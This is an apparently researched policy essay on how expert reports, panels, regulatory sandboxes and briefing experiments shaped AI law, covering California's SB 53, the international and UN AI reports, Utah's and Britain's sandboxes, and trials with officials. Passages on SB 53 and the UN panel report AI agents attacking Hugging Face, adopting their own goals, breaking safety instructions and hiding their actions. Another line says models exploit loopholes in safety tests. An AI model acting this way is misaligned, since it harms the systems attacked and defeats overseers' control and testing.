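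Newsom asked three people to lead a report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads the computing college at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Her AI company gave her an interest in the outcome, but her opposition to the bill made it hard to accuse her of trying to rescue it.

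The leads recruited colleagues from their own institutions. Bommasani and colleagues list 23 authors, 14 of them at Stanford and the rest at Berkeley or Carnegie. Another 24 experts reviewed the draft, which the group published in March 2025 with an online form for comments.

The group received more than 60 submissions. Academics, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The authors summarized the criticisms by subject, said they still disagreed with many of them, and listed the changes they had made. Some commenters thought that thresholds based on computing power were necessary, while others wanted the group to reject them more firmly. The final version criticized the thresholds more strongly. The authors also added a discussion of whistleblowers who are not employees, acknowledged that the First Amendment might limit mandatory disclosure, and put more emphasis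 on starting with a narrow definition of a reportable incident.

The draft California report compared AI with tobacco and oil, industries in which companies concealed what they knew about the harm they caused. Some commenters replied that AI companies already publish a lot about safety. The final report kept both comparisons despite this objection, but states that they are not meant to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

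The group promised commenters privacy, so it did not say who had asked for what. That may have encouraged frank comments, but readers cannot tell which changes the companies wanted. Comments on federal rules are usually public, so Tran and colleagues could compare what businesses and universities submitted.

The group published its final report on June 17, 2025. It took no position on any bill and offered eight principles in a spirit of "trust but verify". Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, earlier that year. At first the bill mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies. Wiener said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, Tech Policy Press reported. On July 9, three weeks after the final report, he expanded the bill to require large developers to disclose how they manage serious risks. Newsom signed it on September 29.

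### What the law adopted and what it left out

| Subject | The working group's advice | SB 53 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish information on training data, safety, security, testing and effects on society | Large developers publish a safety framework and a risk summary for each new model | No duty to report effects on society; summaries of risks from internal use stay confidential |
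| Third-party evaluation | Encourage independent testing and protect the researchers who do it | Large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | No duty to use any, and no legal protection for researchers |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Protects reports of catastrophic dangers, even legal ones | Covers only employees who work on the risk of critical incidents |
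| Incident reporting | Mandatory for developers, voluntary for users; start narrow and revise | Developers report within 15 days; the public may also report | The state agency cannot widen the definition |
| Thresholds | Avoid general measures of company size; do not use computing power alone; keep updating | More than 10^26 training operations; strictest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Relies on both disputed measures; only the legislature can change them |

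The case for more transparency rested partly on an index that scores developers on how much they publish. In 2024, 14 major developers averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for how they reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models on society. SB 53 addresses the first two subjects but not the third.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, shows that legislators copied several of the group's principles almost word for word into its opening findings. The group had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments of transparency, but the legislators left third-party evaluations out of their version of that sentence.

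An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. In the last weeks of the session, legislators removed that requirement and protection for contractors, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly committee wrote that legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to industry lobbying.

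Both sides of the debate over the bill quoted the scholars' report, which contained points in favor of each. Anthropic supported the bill as a way of putting "trust but verify" into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups argued against a threshold based on revenue, quoting the report's warning that a small company can build a risky model, as DeepSeek had shown. They quoted the report accurately, but the scholars had also accepted that exemptions for small businesses could make sense where the aim was to protect start-ups.

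Under SB 53, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. This definition soon proved too narrow, because it did not cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that Wiener called the gap a mistake. The scholars had recommended starting with a narrow definition, but they also advised agencies to review it frequently and suggested giving them the authority to expand it. Legislators adopted the narrow definition without that authority.

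### Did the report change the law?

The timing suggests that the report influenced Wiener's bill, which had no reporting requirements in February and gained them just after the final report. Wiener told a committee that he had incorporated "aspects" of the report, according to a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, and the Office of the Governor of California (2025) credited the group when Newsom signed the law. But Newsom had commissioned the report, and Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his last bill, so both had reasons to be generous with credit.

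The bill's supporters had wanted much of this for years. *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025), from Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, describes the signing as the end of "a multi-year campaign". SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, which was vetoed, already included safety protocols, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. MultiState was surprised by how closely the group's draft principles resembled SB 1047, so some of the influence may have run from that bill to the scholars.

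New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, provides a rough comparison. It required safety frameworks and incident reports, and it protected whistleblowers, including contractors. Legislators could evidently reach those ideas without Newsom's working group. But the Assembly committee identified two features of SB 53 that the group had recommended and the New York bill lacked: a transparency report for each released model and a channel for raising concerns inside the company. Those two provisions are the most likely to have come from the group's report.

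The report probably mattered most in making a second bill acceptable to Newsom. He had asked for a scientific basis, and a group whose leaders included an opponent of SB 1047 had supplied one. The report had much less effect where companies objected. Even so, some of its wording appears in a statute, which is not true of Stanford's courses or the NIST consortium.

SB 53 gives the working group no further role. Three of its members, Scott Singer, Ian Klaus and Cuéllar, have continued the work on their own and helped write *Trust but Verify* (2026), a 13-author Carnegie report on putting the law into practice. By then New York and Illinois also had frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

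### An international report without recommendations

The governments at Bletchley Park wanted a shared account of what scientists knew about advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report. He and more than 30 other people wrote the second edition, which appeared in February 2026.

Specialists review early drafts. A complete draft then goes to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Bengio and colleagues list China among the nominating countries, but not the United States, where most of the leading developers are. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed the 2026 draft.

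The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government or company can veto a sentence. Governments have far more control over the climate reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries they approve line by line. Bengio's report does rely heavily on British support. Nine AISI staff worked in its secretariat alongside a team from Mila, a research institute in Quebec.

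The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies. It describes ways to manage risk, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, but leaves the choice to governments. This goes further than OTA's practice of listing options. The restriction helps experts from rival countries work on one text, and it makes the report harder to dismiss as lobbying. But the report gives officials who have to draft a rule less direct help than California's eight principles do.

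The 2026 edition is discouraging about the evidence available to policymakers. AI-made scams and sexual images are well documented, but researchers have little systematic data on how common or severe the harm is. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. A minister can learn from this that the developers were uncertain, but not how likely an attack is. Testing before release has also become less reliable, partly because models exploit loopholes in the tests.

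The International AI Safety Report considers it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. It uses new work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to make these possibilities more concrete. The range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it means governments have to plan for very different futures.

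A yearly report also dates quickly. The first edition came out in January 2025. By the second, AI agents could reliably finish some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Bengio's team had already decided the field was moving too fast for one annual publication, so it issued two shorter Key Updates in 2025. The October update covered new capabilities and what they meant for risk, and the November one covered technical safeguards and risk management.

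### How governments have used it

The best-documented use of the International AI Safety Report is in California. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's risks on its first edition, taking from it the evidence dilemma and the division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The Assembly committee's staff then cited the international report repeatedly when they explained SB 53 to legislators, and quoted its description of the dilemma at length.

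Some of its language ended up in the statute. Bommasani and colleagues, summarizing the international report, listed "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control" among the risks with unclear but growing evidence. The legislature's findings list the same three risks in the same order and attribute them to "malicious uses and malfunctions", two of the international report's categories.

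The report helped legislators describe the problem, but the duties in SB 53 came from elsewhere. British and Indian ministers praised the 2026 edition in its forewords, but they were backers of the report, and their praise isn't evidence that they acted on it.

### The United Nations panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations (2026), it has 40 members, chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, and Bengio chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. They are to report every year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments that the same resolution set up.

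The panel first met on March 3, 2026, and released a preliminary report on July 1, days before the first Dialogue in Geneva. Its 40 members had only four months to agree on a text about all of AI. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reports the panel's finding that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it will double about 1.5 to 2.5 times in the ten months before the next Dialogue, which Fudan University reports will be in New York in May 2027.

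The panel has already issued a brief between yearly reports, on the attack on Hugging Face. It released an unedited advance version on September 21, about two months after the attack. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarizes the brief's findings. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control more capable agents.

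The two international efforts were supposed to divide the work. Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 edition of its report to risks at the frontier of AI and dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN panel's broader work. The panel nevertheless devoted its first brief to loss of control, one of the main subjects Bengio's team had kept. Some overlap is useful, because the panel answers to every UN member state, including many that nominated nobody to Bengio's report. But ministries with few AI specialists will now receive two sets of findings on the same risk, from bodies with the same chair.

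At the July launch, Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "We can no longer say we did not know" (his remarks are on the United Nations website). However, the panel's findings go to a Dialogue that cannot bind any country, while California's scholars reported to a governor who could sign a bill into law.

### Do large panels produce bland reports?

Large panels may settle on language that nobody objects to. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) criticizes the panel's preliminary report for this. The panel's 40 members agreed on a definition of AI close to those of the OECD and the European Union, but it mentions the people who design and train the systems even less. Salvaggio argues that this attempt at neutrality was itself political, because laws that borrow the definition may leave out who is responsible.

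Definitions do spread this way, as they did from the international report to SB 53. But Salvaggio also quotes a passage in which the panel calls decisions about design and deployment the primary drivers of harm, so the members had not forgotten human responsibility. Their September brief was not bland either. In announcing it, the panel declared that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

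Members of Bengio's team don't have to agree on everything in the International AI Safety Report, and Bommasani and colleagues praised the first edition for recording where experts disagreed. Such a record is more useful to officials than an artificial consensus, if they read beyond the summary.

### Who gets chosen

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes a tension that affects every such panel. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists lose credibility if governments influence what they write. A panel with members from every region may win wider trust than one that a few professors assembled from their own universities. California's approach was simpler, and within nine months it produced a report that legislators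 could use.

The three groups also share several people. Bengio chairs one international body, co-chairs the other and reviewed the California draft. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, the lead writers of the California report, helped write the 2026 international report. Officials should not count agreement among these reports as three independent opinions. This matters most for the danger of loss of control, because Bengio has warned about it publicly for years and experts disagree widely about it.

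Bengio's team can reply that it included prominent skeptics. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, contributed to the 2026 edition as a writer and a senior adviser. Their involvement makes it harder to call the report one-sided, though readers cannot tell how often the writers accepted the skeptics' advice.

### The limits of published evidence

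All three groups depend largely on what companies and researchers have made public. Companies that review a draft can correct mistakes about their models, but they choose what else to reveal. AISI has access to unreleased models and helps run Bengio's secretariat, but the report synthesizes existing research, so it will tend to miss the newest internal systems, which officials most need to know about.

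Bommasani and colleagues gave two answers. The first was that evidence includes more than past harm. They pointed out that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode, and they drew on simulations, the histories of other industries, and tests of AI. This is a good argument against waiting for a disaster, but nobody can learn from history what a particular unreleased model can do.

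Their second answer was that governments should make companies produce the missing evidence through disclosure and incident reports. SB 53 has started to do this, but only officials who need to know may read the confidential summaries of internal risks, so another group of outside scholars might never see them. From January 1, 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must also give the legislature and the governor a yearly report on critical incidents, with identifying details removed. That report could omit an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because developers will not have to report such an attack unless legislators widen the definition of a critical incident.

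## Supervised trials that teach regulators: Utah's learning laboratory and Britain's AI Growth Lab

California's scholars and the international panels relied mostly on published evidence. A regulatory sandbox can give a government its own evidence, because officials temporarily relax the rules for a product and watch it while people use it. If the product does well, legislators can change the rules for everyone. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened an influential early sandbox for financial technology in 2016. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025), a consultation paper from what was then Britain's technology department, lists the European Union, Japan and Singapore among the places that later announced or set up sandboxes for AI.

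### How Utah's laboratory works

Utah's legislature created the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 through SB 149 and told it to run a "learning laboratory". Fierce Healthcare's *Utah's new AI Office zeroes in on generative AI in mental healthcare* reported that Zach Boyd, a mathematics professor at Brigham Young University, took leave to lead the office. A summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board lists only four staff, so the office depends heavily on learning from outsiders.

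The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy studies a few topics at a time, which it calls its learning agenda. The law requires it to consult state agencies, industry, Utah's universities and other experts when it chooses them. According to its *Policy Work*, the office looks for questions where the technology is moving faster than the law. In slides for legislators, Boyd described the office's default as "observe and learn", which means taking no action. If that is not enough, the office considers clarifying existing law before proposing a new one.

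A company that wants to test a product can apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement. Under the 2024 law, it must show that it has the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, that the benefits to consumers may outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan to monitor and limit those risks. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it once. The agreement can lower the fines a company faces or give the company time to fix a violation before any penalty.

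The office and the company negotiate what the company will test, which safeguards it will use and what it must disclose. The 2024 law also requires the company to report immediately any harm to consumers, breach of privacy or unauthorized use of data. Any rule the agreement does not mention still applies, and signing does not mean the state endorses the product.

Before November 30 each year, the office must report to a legislative committee on its findings, its agreements and any legislation it recommends. This gives the laboratory a regular way to inform legislators' decisions, which Stanford's courses and the Brookings incubator lack.

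### Mental-health chatbots

The office chose mental-health chatbots as its first topic in July 2024, according to Axios' *Utah leads multistate push to regulate AI in health care* (2024). People in Utah were already using chatbots for support when clinics were closed and for less than clinics charged. But the rules for therapists did not cover chatbots, and there were few limits on what companies could do with users' most private disclosures.

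The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy surveyed licensed professionals, went on a listening tour and convened panels and focus groups. The office reported in its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024) that about 5% of Utah's therapists said AI had harmed a client. This figure is a share of therapists, so it doesn't measure how many users were harmed. The office also found that therapists were unsure what professional ethics allowed. Some avoided AI, while others used unproven methods. Developers did not know how a chatbot could legally do work that normally requires a license.

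By the time of that report, the office had signed a mitigation agreement with ElizaChat, which makes a mental-health chatbot. The office was also drafting legislation, which the state enacted as HB 452 in March 2025.

| The office's proposal in 2024 | The outcome |
|---|---|
| Ban the sale of users' conversations and data | HB 452 restricts how companies use and sell personal information |
| Limit advertising, to avoid conflicts of interest | HB 452 restricts marketing to users |
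| Explain a chatbot's abilities and limits clearly | HB 452 requires disclosures, including that the chatbot is AI |
| Protect developers that follow clinical best practices, monitor bad outcomes and get an outside safety audit | HB 452 gives some legal protection to companies that follow its requirements for safety policies |
| Clarify how licensed therapists may use AI | The office published a 54-page guidance letter |

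In its summary of the bill, the Utah Legislature (2025) calls the protection for developers a "rebuttable presumption", which means a court sides with the company unless the other party's evidence persuades it otherwise.

The close match between the proposals and the law is good evidence that the office's work mattered, but the trial probably contributed little. The office's 2024 report contains no results from ElizaChat, and the office credits its research and "stakeholder engagement" for the law. The limits on advertising resemble rules that already applied to human therapists. The disclosure rule also had a precedent in SB 149, which required disclosure when people dealt with AI in a regulated occupation, as MultiState's *Utah's Measured Approach to Mental Health AI* explains.

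The office was also inclined to legislate from the start. When it opened, Fierce Healthcare reported that a draft chatbot bill would probably circulate by the end of the year. The consultation seems to have influenced the law's requirements more than Utah's decision to pass it.

Even a longer trial with ElizaChat, which had asked the state for supervision, could not have shown how a company as different as Character.AI treated its users. The office cited a suicide linked to Character.AI, a general companion service, as a sign of growing harm. Lawmakers often most need to know about companies that don't want to work with regulators, and those companies are less likely to join a sandbox.

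### Utah's later topics

In 2025 the office studied how people can tell whether an image, voice or document is authentic. It looked at which labeling methods work in ordinary use, since some labels are lost when someone takes a screenshot. It says the findings helped inform HB 276, a 2026 law that protects people against deepfakes made without their consent and requires information about where digital content came from. The office's account describes a review of available methods rather than a trial with a company.

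The 2026 agenda has three topics: AI in health care, liability when AI contributes to harm, and agents that buy things, make bookings or move money for someone. In health care, the office is looking for gaps that a written interpretation from the state could close faster than legislation. It can now also sign "joint interpretation agreements", which set out how an existing rule applies to a company's product. For liability, the office wants to place responsibility with whoever made the real decision, which could be the developer, business, professional or user.

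Two laws in two years is a better record than most interfaces have, although most of the evidence for the office's influence comes from the office and its partners. Boyd also helped write a favorable commentary on the chatbot review in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, according to the University of Utah's SCI Institute.

### Britain's plan for an AI Growth Lab

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has proposed an AI Growth Lab that could operate in any part of the economy. Parliament would let ministers create a sandbox for a particular use of AI and suspend or modify specified rules for a limited time, whereas most British sandboxes only advise companies on existing rules. Each company would get a license setting out its safeguards, and the Lab could stop a trial at any point. Either central government or a lead regulator would run the Lab.

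DSIT's example from radiology shows what officials might learn. British radiation rules require an identifiable, registered health professional to take responsibility for interpreting a scan. An AI system can flag an abnormality or draft a report, but it cannot legally interpret the scan alone. A supervised trial could let it do so in a few hospitals, and officials could compare its errors and delays with those of radiologists, which they cannot do in normal practice while the law requires a professional to be responsible.

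DSIT intends to make safety provisions, consumer protections and workers' rights "red lines" that no trial could cross, but the radiation rules in this example are themselves meant to protect patients. Legislators would have to decide which parts of a safety law are essential and which merely assume that a human does the work.

DSIT supported its case with evidence that the FCA's innovation program, which includes its sandbox, brought products to market 40% faster than standard authorization. The speed matters to companies, but it does not show that regulators learned more or that the products were safer.

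### From consultation to a smaller start

The consultation ran from October 21, 2025, to January 7, 2026, and DSIT promised to publish a summary of the responses. An MP later asked whether DSIT planned to publish a response, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not commit to one in his written answer on June 5, 2026. The government had already decided to legislate. Pinsent Masons' *King's Speech* reported in May that a Regulating for Growth Bill would allow "cross-economy" sandboxes.

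On June 8 the government launched a version of the Lab that needs no new law. *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services* describes a program in which three legal services regulators and the data protection regulator together answer companies' questions, for example about client confidentiality or how a firm may use clients' data. Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications* reported that the government would choose about a dozen ideas for a nine-month process, and that the Lab "cannot change legislation or create exemptions from the law".

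Applications closed on September 27. According to a government listing for applicants, also titled *AI Growth Lab*, the work was due to run from early November to July 30, 2027. Participants get no money or protection from enforcement. By early December the government did not appear to have named them.

The stronger version depends on Parliament. The government promised in a September 7 press release, *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth*, that the new powers would be "ready to deploy next year". On November 25, Business Quarter's *Government revives business regulation reform executive* (2026) still described the bill as proposed. More than a year after the consultation opened, Britain's AI Growth Lab could explain rules but could not test what happens without them.

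### The engineers' objections

The Royal Academy of Engineering's consultation response, *AI Growth Lab*, favors a Lab run by central government with staff from the regulators. But it warns that people could misread a successful pilot as proof that a product is safe everywhere.

Simple statistics support the warning. If *n* people use a product and none suffers serious harm, the rate of serious harm could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a trial with 1,000 people and no serious harm, the rate could therefore be three in 1,000, or 3,000 people among a million users. The real uncertainty is greater, because trial participants may get closer attention than later customers or use the product for easier tasks.

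The government says it would make a change permanent only if the evidence showed that it was safe and effective. Its July guidance for businesses, *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), does not define how much evidence would be enough. The Academy would allow faster permanent changes only after independent validation of the results, tests with a varied group of participants and a good understanding of the risks. The Academy's standard is much clearer, and the government could write it into the bill.

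Regulators need detailed evidence, but sharing it among several agencies increases the risk of exposing trade secrets, personal data or security weaknesses. The Academy fears this risk could deter start-ups from taking part. DSIT asked for ideas on protecting participants' patents, and the July guidance includes a promise to share "insights and learning" transparently, but neither establishes what a company could keep confidential. The Academy suggests a public summary of each trial and, where necessary, a technical annex for regulators. Agreeing in advance on what a company must disclose, as Utah does, would also help.

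The Academy's third worry is that the Lab could produce general analysis that never becomes practical guidance. The government has a stronger answer to this worry, at least in principle. It wants the power to make successful changes permanent through secondary legislation, which is usually quicker than passing a new act. Carr (2026), in *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, thought the bill had a reasonably good chance of helping regulation adapt faster, but doubted that the government could make sandbox changes permanent quickly. The advisory Lab has no such power, so its findings will matter only if regulators use them to revise their own rules and guidance.

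Even a successful Lab might solve the wrong problem, because exemptions from rules would not fix a lack of skills, poorly prepared data or the difficulty of matching data to what AI can do. The Royal Statistical Society's *What the AI Growth Lab gets right* argues that these are the biggest barriers to using AI.

When the British government announced the sandbox powers in September, it also told ministers that public consultations are not always required. Utah's experience suggests caution about skipping them, because its survey and panels appear to have contributed far more to its chatbot law than its trial did. A dozen British trials would not replace the evidence that surveys and panels provide.

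### A duty to run sandboxes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to run at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other countries. The original deadline was August 2, 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it by a year. Spain started early and chose 12 AI systems for its first trial in 2025.

The act also requires authorities to record what they learn. When a trial ends, the authority must give the company a report on the activities and results, which the company can use to help show that it complies with the act. Authorities must also report every year to the European Commission's AI Office, so countries can learn from each other's trials. A company that follows the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the act, but it remains liable for harm to others.

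### Products in use and models nobody has released

Sandboxes are best at showing how a product works in a particular place. Britain's medicines regulator already runs one for medical AI, the AI Airlock, which now has funding for several years, according to *Regulation Update* (2026). One of its subjects is software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. Developers want to update it often, and the regulator wants to know which updates could endanger patients. That depends partly on how carefully busy doctors check the notes, which a laboratory test of the underlying model would not show.

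Many of these products run on a frontier model built by another company. The company in the sandbox may know little about how the developer trained the model. The developer may also replace the model during the trial, so a regulator could finish with good evidence about a product that has already changed. At the rates AISI has measured, the length of cyber tasks AI systems can complete would grow roughly two- to fourfold during the nine-month legal services program.

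A sandbox is also a poor way to learn about an unreleased frontier model. Companies join because they want relief from a rule or help in understanding one. A sandbox has little to offer a developer that uses a model only internally, because the developer has no customers to reach and no British law requires it to let the government test the model. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) listed statutory powers for model access and controls on internal use among the gaps in British law. DSIT expected a centrally run Growth Lab to draw on AISI's knowledge of advanced AI when anticipating new products, so the Lab would depend on AISI for this knowledge rather than supply it.

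## What experiments show about officials' use of research

Utah's office can point to laws that match its proposals, but nobody knows what legislators would have passed without it. The same uncertainty applies to Stanford's boot camp and most other interfaces. A randomized trial can reduce it, because researchers choose at random which officials receive a briefing and then compare them with the rest. Any later difference between the groups comes from the briefing or from luck, and statistics can estimate how large a difference luck alone could produce.

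Researchers have run experiments on officials' use of research with mayors in Brazil, congressional offices in Washington and state legislators across the United States. Only the experiment with state legislators concerned AI, and it measured clicks and webinar attendance rather than bills or votes.

### A briefing for Brazilian mayors

Brazilian mayors have wide personal control over local policy, so local practice can change quickly when a mayor changes their mind. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment at a 2016 convention for mayors about to begin a term. The researchers randomly chose 881 of 1,818 mayors to invite to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor explained what earlier trials had found about the letters, took questions and handed out a short brief.

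Interviewers phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited. They reached at least one official in 81% of the municipalities. About 32% of the control group used reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points (standard error 5.3). The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points, so the true effect could be negligible or large.

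The mayors who chose to attend were younger and better educated than the others, and might have adopted the letters anyway. Hjort and colleagues therefore compared all the mayors they had invited with all those they had not, then scaled up the difference to account for the invited mayors who did not attend.

Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended. About ten extra municipalities adopted the letters for every 100 mayors who attended, but only about four (0.379 × 10.3) did for every 100 invited, with a plausible range from zero to eight. A government planning a similar program should use the smaller number, because it can invite politicians but can't make them attend.

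The session had no detectable effect on two other practices, online purchasing and financial rewards for paying taxes. Tax officials in the invited towns had more accurate beliefs about the letters, which suggests that mayors passed the information on. But some mayors may simply have learned that such letters existed, and a recommendation without the research might have worked as well. The researchers could not observe whether the towns collected more tax.

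In a separate experiment, the team offered research on early childhood programs to 764 officials from 579 municipalities. The officials gave up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn a study's result, and gave more weight to studies with larger samples. About a quarter did not change their estimates after seeing a result.

### Matching researchers with congressional offices

A team based at Penn State University tested a longer relationship between researchers and officials than the single lecture Brazil's mayors heard. In its program in the US Congress, called the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, staff first ask a congressional office what it needs to know. They then train researchers in the relevant field, introduce a small group of them to the office, and help them respond to requests for briefs, testimony or comments on a draft bill. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy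 impact* reports that ten offices made 79 such requests in an early pilot.

Crowley, Scott and colleagues report the full trial, which covered child and family policy, in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved* (2021). They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to the program or to a control group that received only publicly available research materials. They separately randomized 226 researchers to the program or to standard training materials.

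In the six months after the program began in 2019, the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families. Coders looked for research language, such as a reference to a study, a statistical result or a call for new research, and found it in 108 of the bills. The program did not make offices more likely to introduce a bill on children and families, but "23.30% more" of the program offices introduced at least one bill with research language.

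That phrase could mean a gap of 23.3 percentage points or a relative increase of 23.3%. Across the whole trial, 65% of offices introduced such a bill. If the two groups were about equal in size, a gap of 23.3 points would mean that about 77% of program offices did so, compared with 54% of the others, or 23 extra offices per hundred. A relative increase would mean about 72% compared with 58%, or 14 extra offices per hundred.

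In *To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together*, an article for Issues in Science and Technology, Crowley and Scott later called the difference statistically significant. With so few offices, a simple test would find a 23-point gap significant but not a 14-point one, so 23 points is the more likely reading. The trial's main text gives no confidence interval. A rough calculation puts it at 4 to 42 points, which is encouraging but very wide.

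The outcome measure is also weak because it counted any bill that used research language, whether or not the bill described the research correctly or drew a sensible conclusion from it. *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* (Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues, 2024), a study of science fellows and the staff they worked with, found that congressional staff most often use science to support positions their office already holds. Some of the extra research language may therefore have been added to bills that the research did not influence.

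The trial's survey provides some evidence against this. Staff in the program offices valued research 7% more highly as a way to understand an issue, but no more highly as a way to justify or oppose existing proposals. However, the survey measured the attitudes staff reported, not how they wrote the bills. Staff also did not value research more highly for making specific policy decisions, the use that most interests a regulator.

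The same team developed and evaluated the program, so an independent replication would be especially valuable. Crowley and colleagues report that partners in Texas ran the program with about 20 state legislators. This shows that others can run it, but not that it has the same effect elsewhere. Penn State now has two larger trials, each covering 30 states. One concerns substance misuse, according to MedPath's *Testing Strategies to Improve Substance Misuse Prevention Research Use in State Policy*, and the other child abuse, according to FindATrial's *Helping policymakers use evidence to protect children*. Neither appears to have any published results yet.

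### Emails about AI policy

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a trial about AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, and they randomly assigned each office one of six messages. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. The control message only described the think tank.

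The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories worked as well as expertise, though their abstract gives no margin of error.

These are relative increases, so the practical gain depends on how many offices would have engaged anyway. If 5% of the control group had engaged, expert information would have attracted 1.4 more offices per hundred. At 20%, it would have attracted 5.6 more. Neither figure measures whether a legislator understood the material, remembered it or voted differently.

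Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws were more likely to respond, as were offices in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. Schiff and Schiff (2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*) point out that legislatures with few staff probably need outside help the most, but their offices are less likely to respond to emails.

Later email trials on other subjects suggest that the result on stories is less general. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* reports that legislators opened and answered emails about substance use less often when the senders told someone else's story. The think tank's AI emails about Robert Williams also told someone else's story, so their success may have depended on the subject, the sender or the year.

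Simple targeting has done better. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* reports that in four quick trials with legislators and staff, personalizing the subject line and choosing recipients by their committee most often increased engagement. A message may also affect the two parties differently, as Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data* when they sent about 6,500 state legislators emails on childhood trauma.

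In a large trial described in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023) sent research on COVID-19 to state legislators and then examined their public social media posts. The trial assigned 3,034 members of health committees to receive the material and 1,016 legislators to a control group, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Legislators who received the material used some kinds of research language more often and another kind less often. It is hard to tell from this mixed result whether they were better informed.

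### What companies put in writing

In all these trials, the information came from researchers with no product to sell. Officials who regulate AI also hear from companies, and no experiment has assigned them at random to meet lobbyists. The closest evidence comes from public comments on proposed rules and requests for information.

Tran and colleagues (November 2026) searched the Federal Register and kept 40 requests for comment that concerned AI and had led to a government response. These requests had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical letters from mass campaigns. Of the remaining 2,664 comments, 709 came from businesses.

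A language model extracted the citations from each comment. The researchers checked its output against about 100 comments they had marked up by hand. About 80% of what the model extracted was correct, and it found 81% to 90% of the citations, depending on the format. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites.

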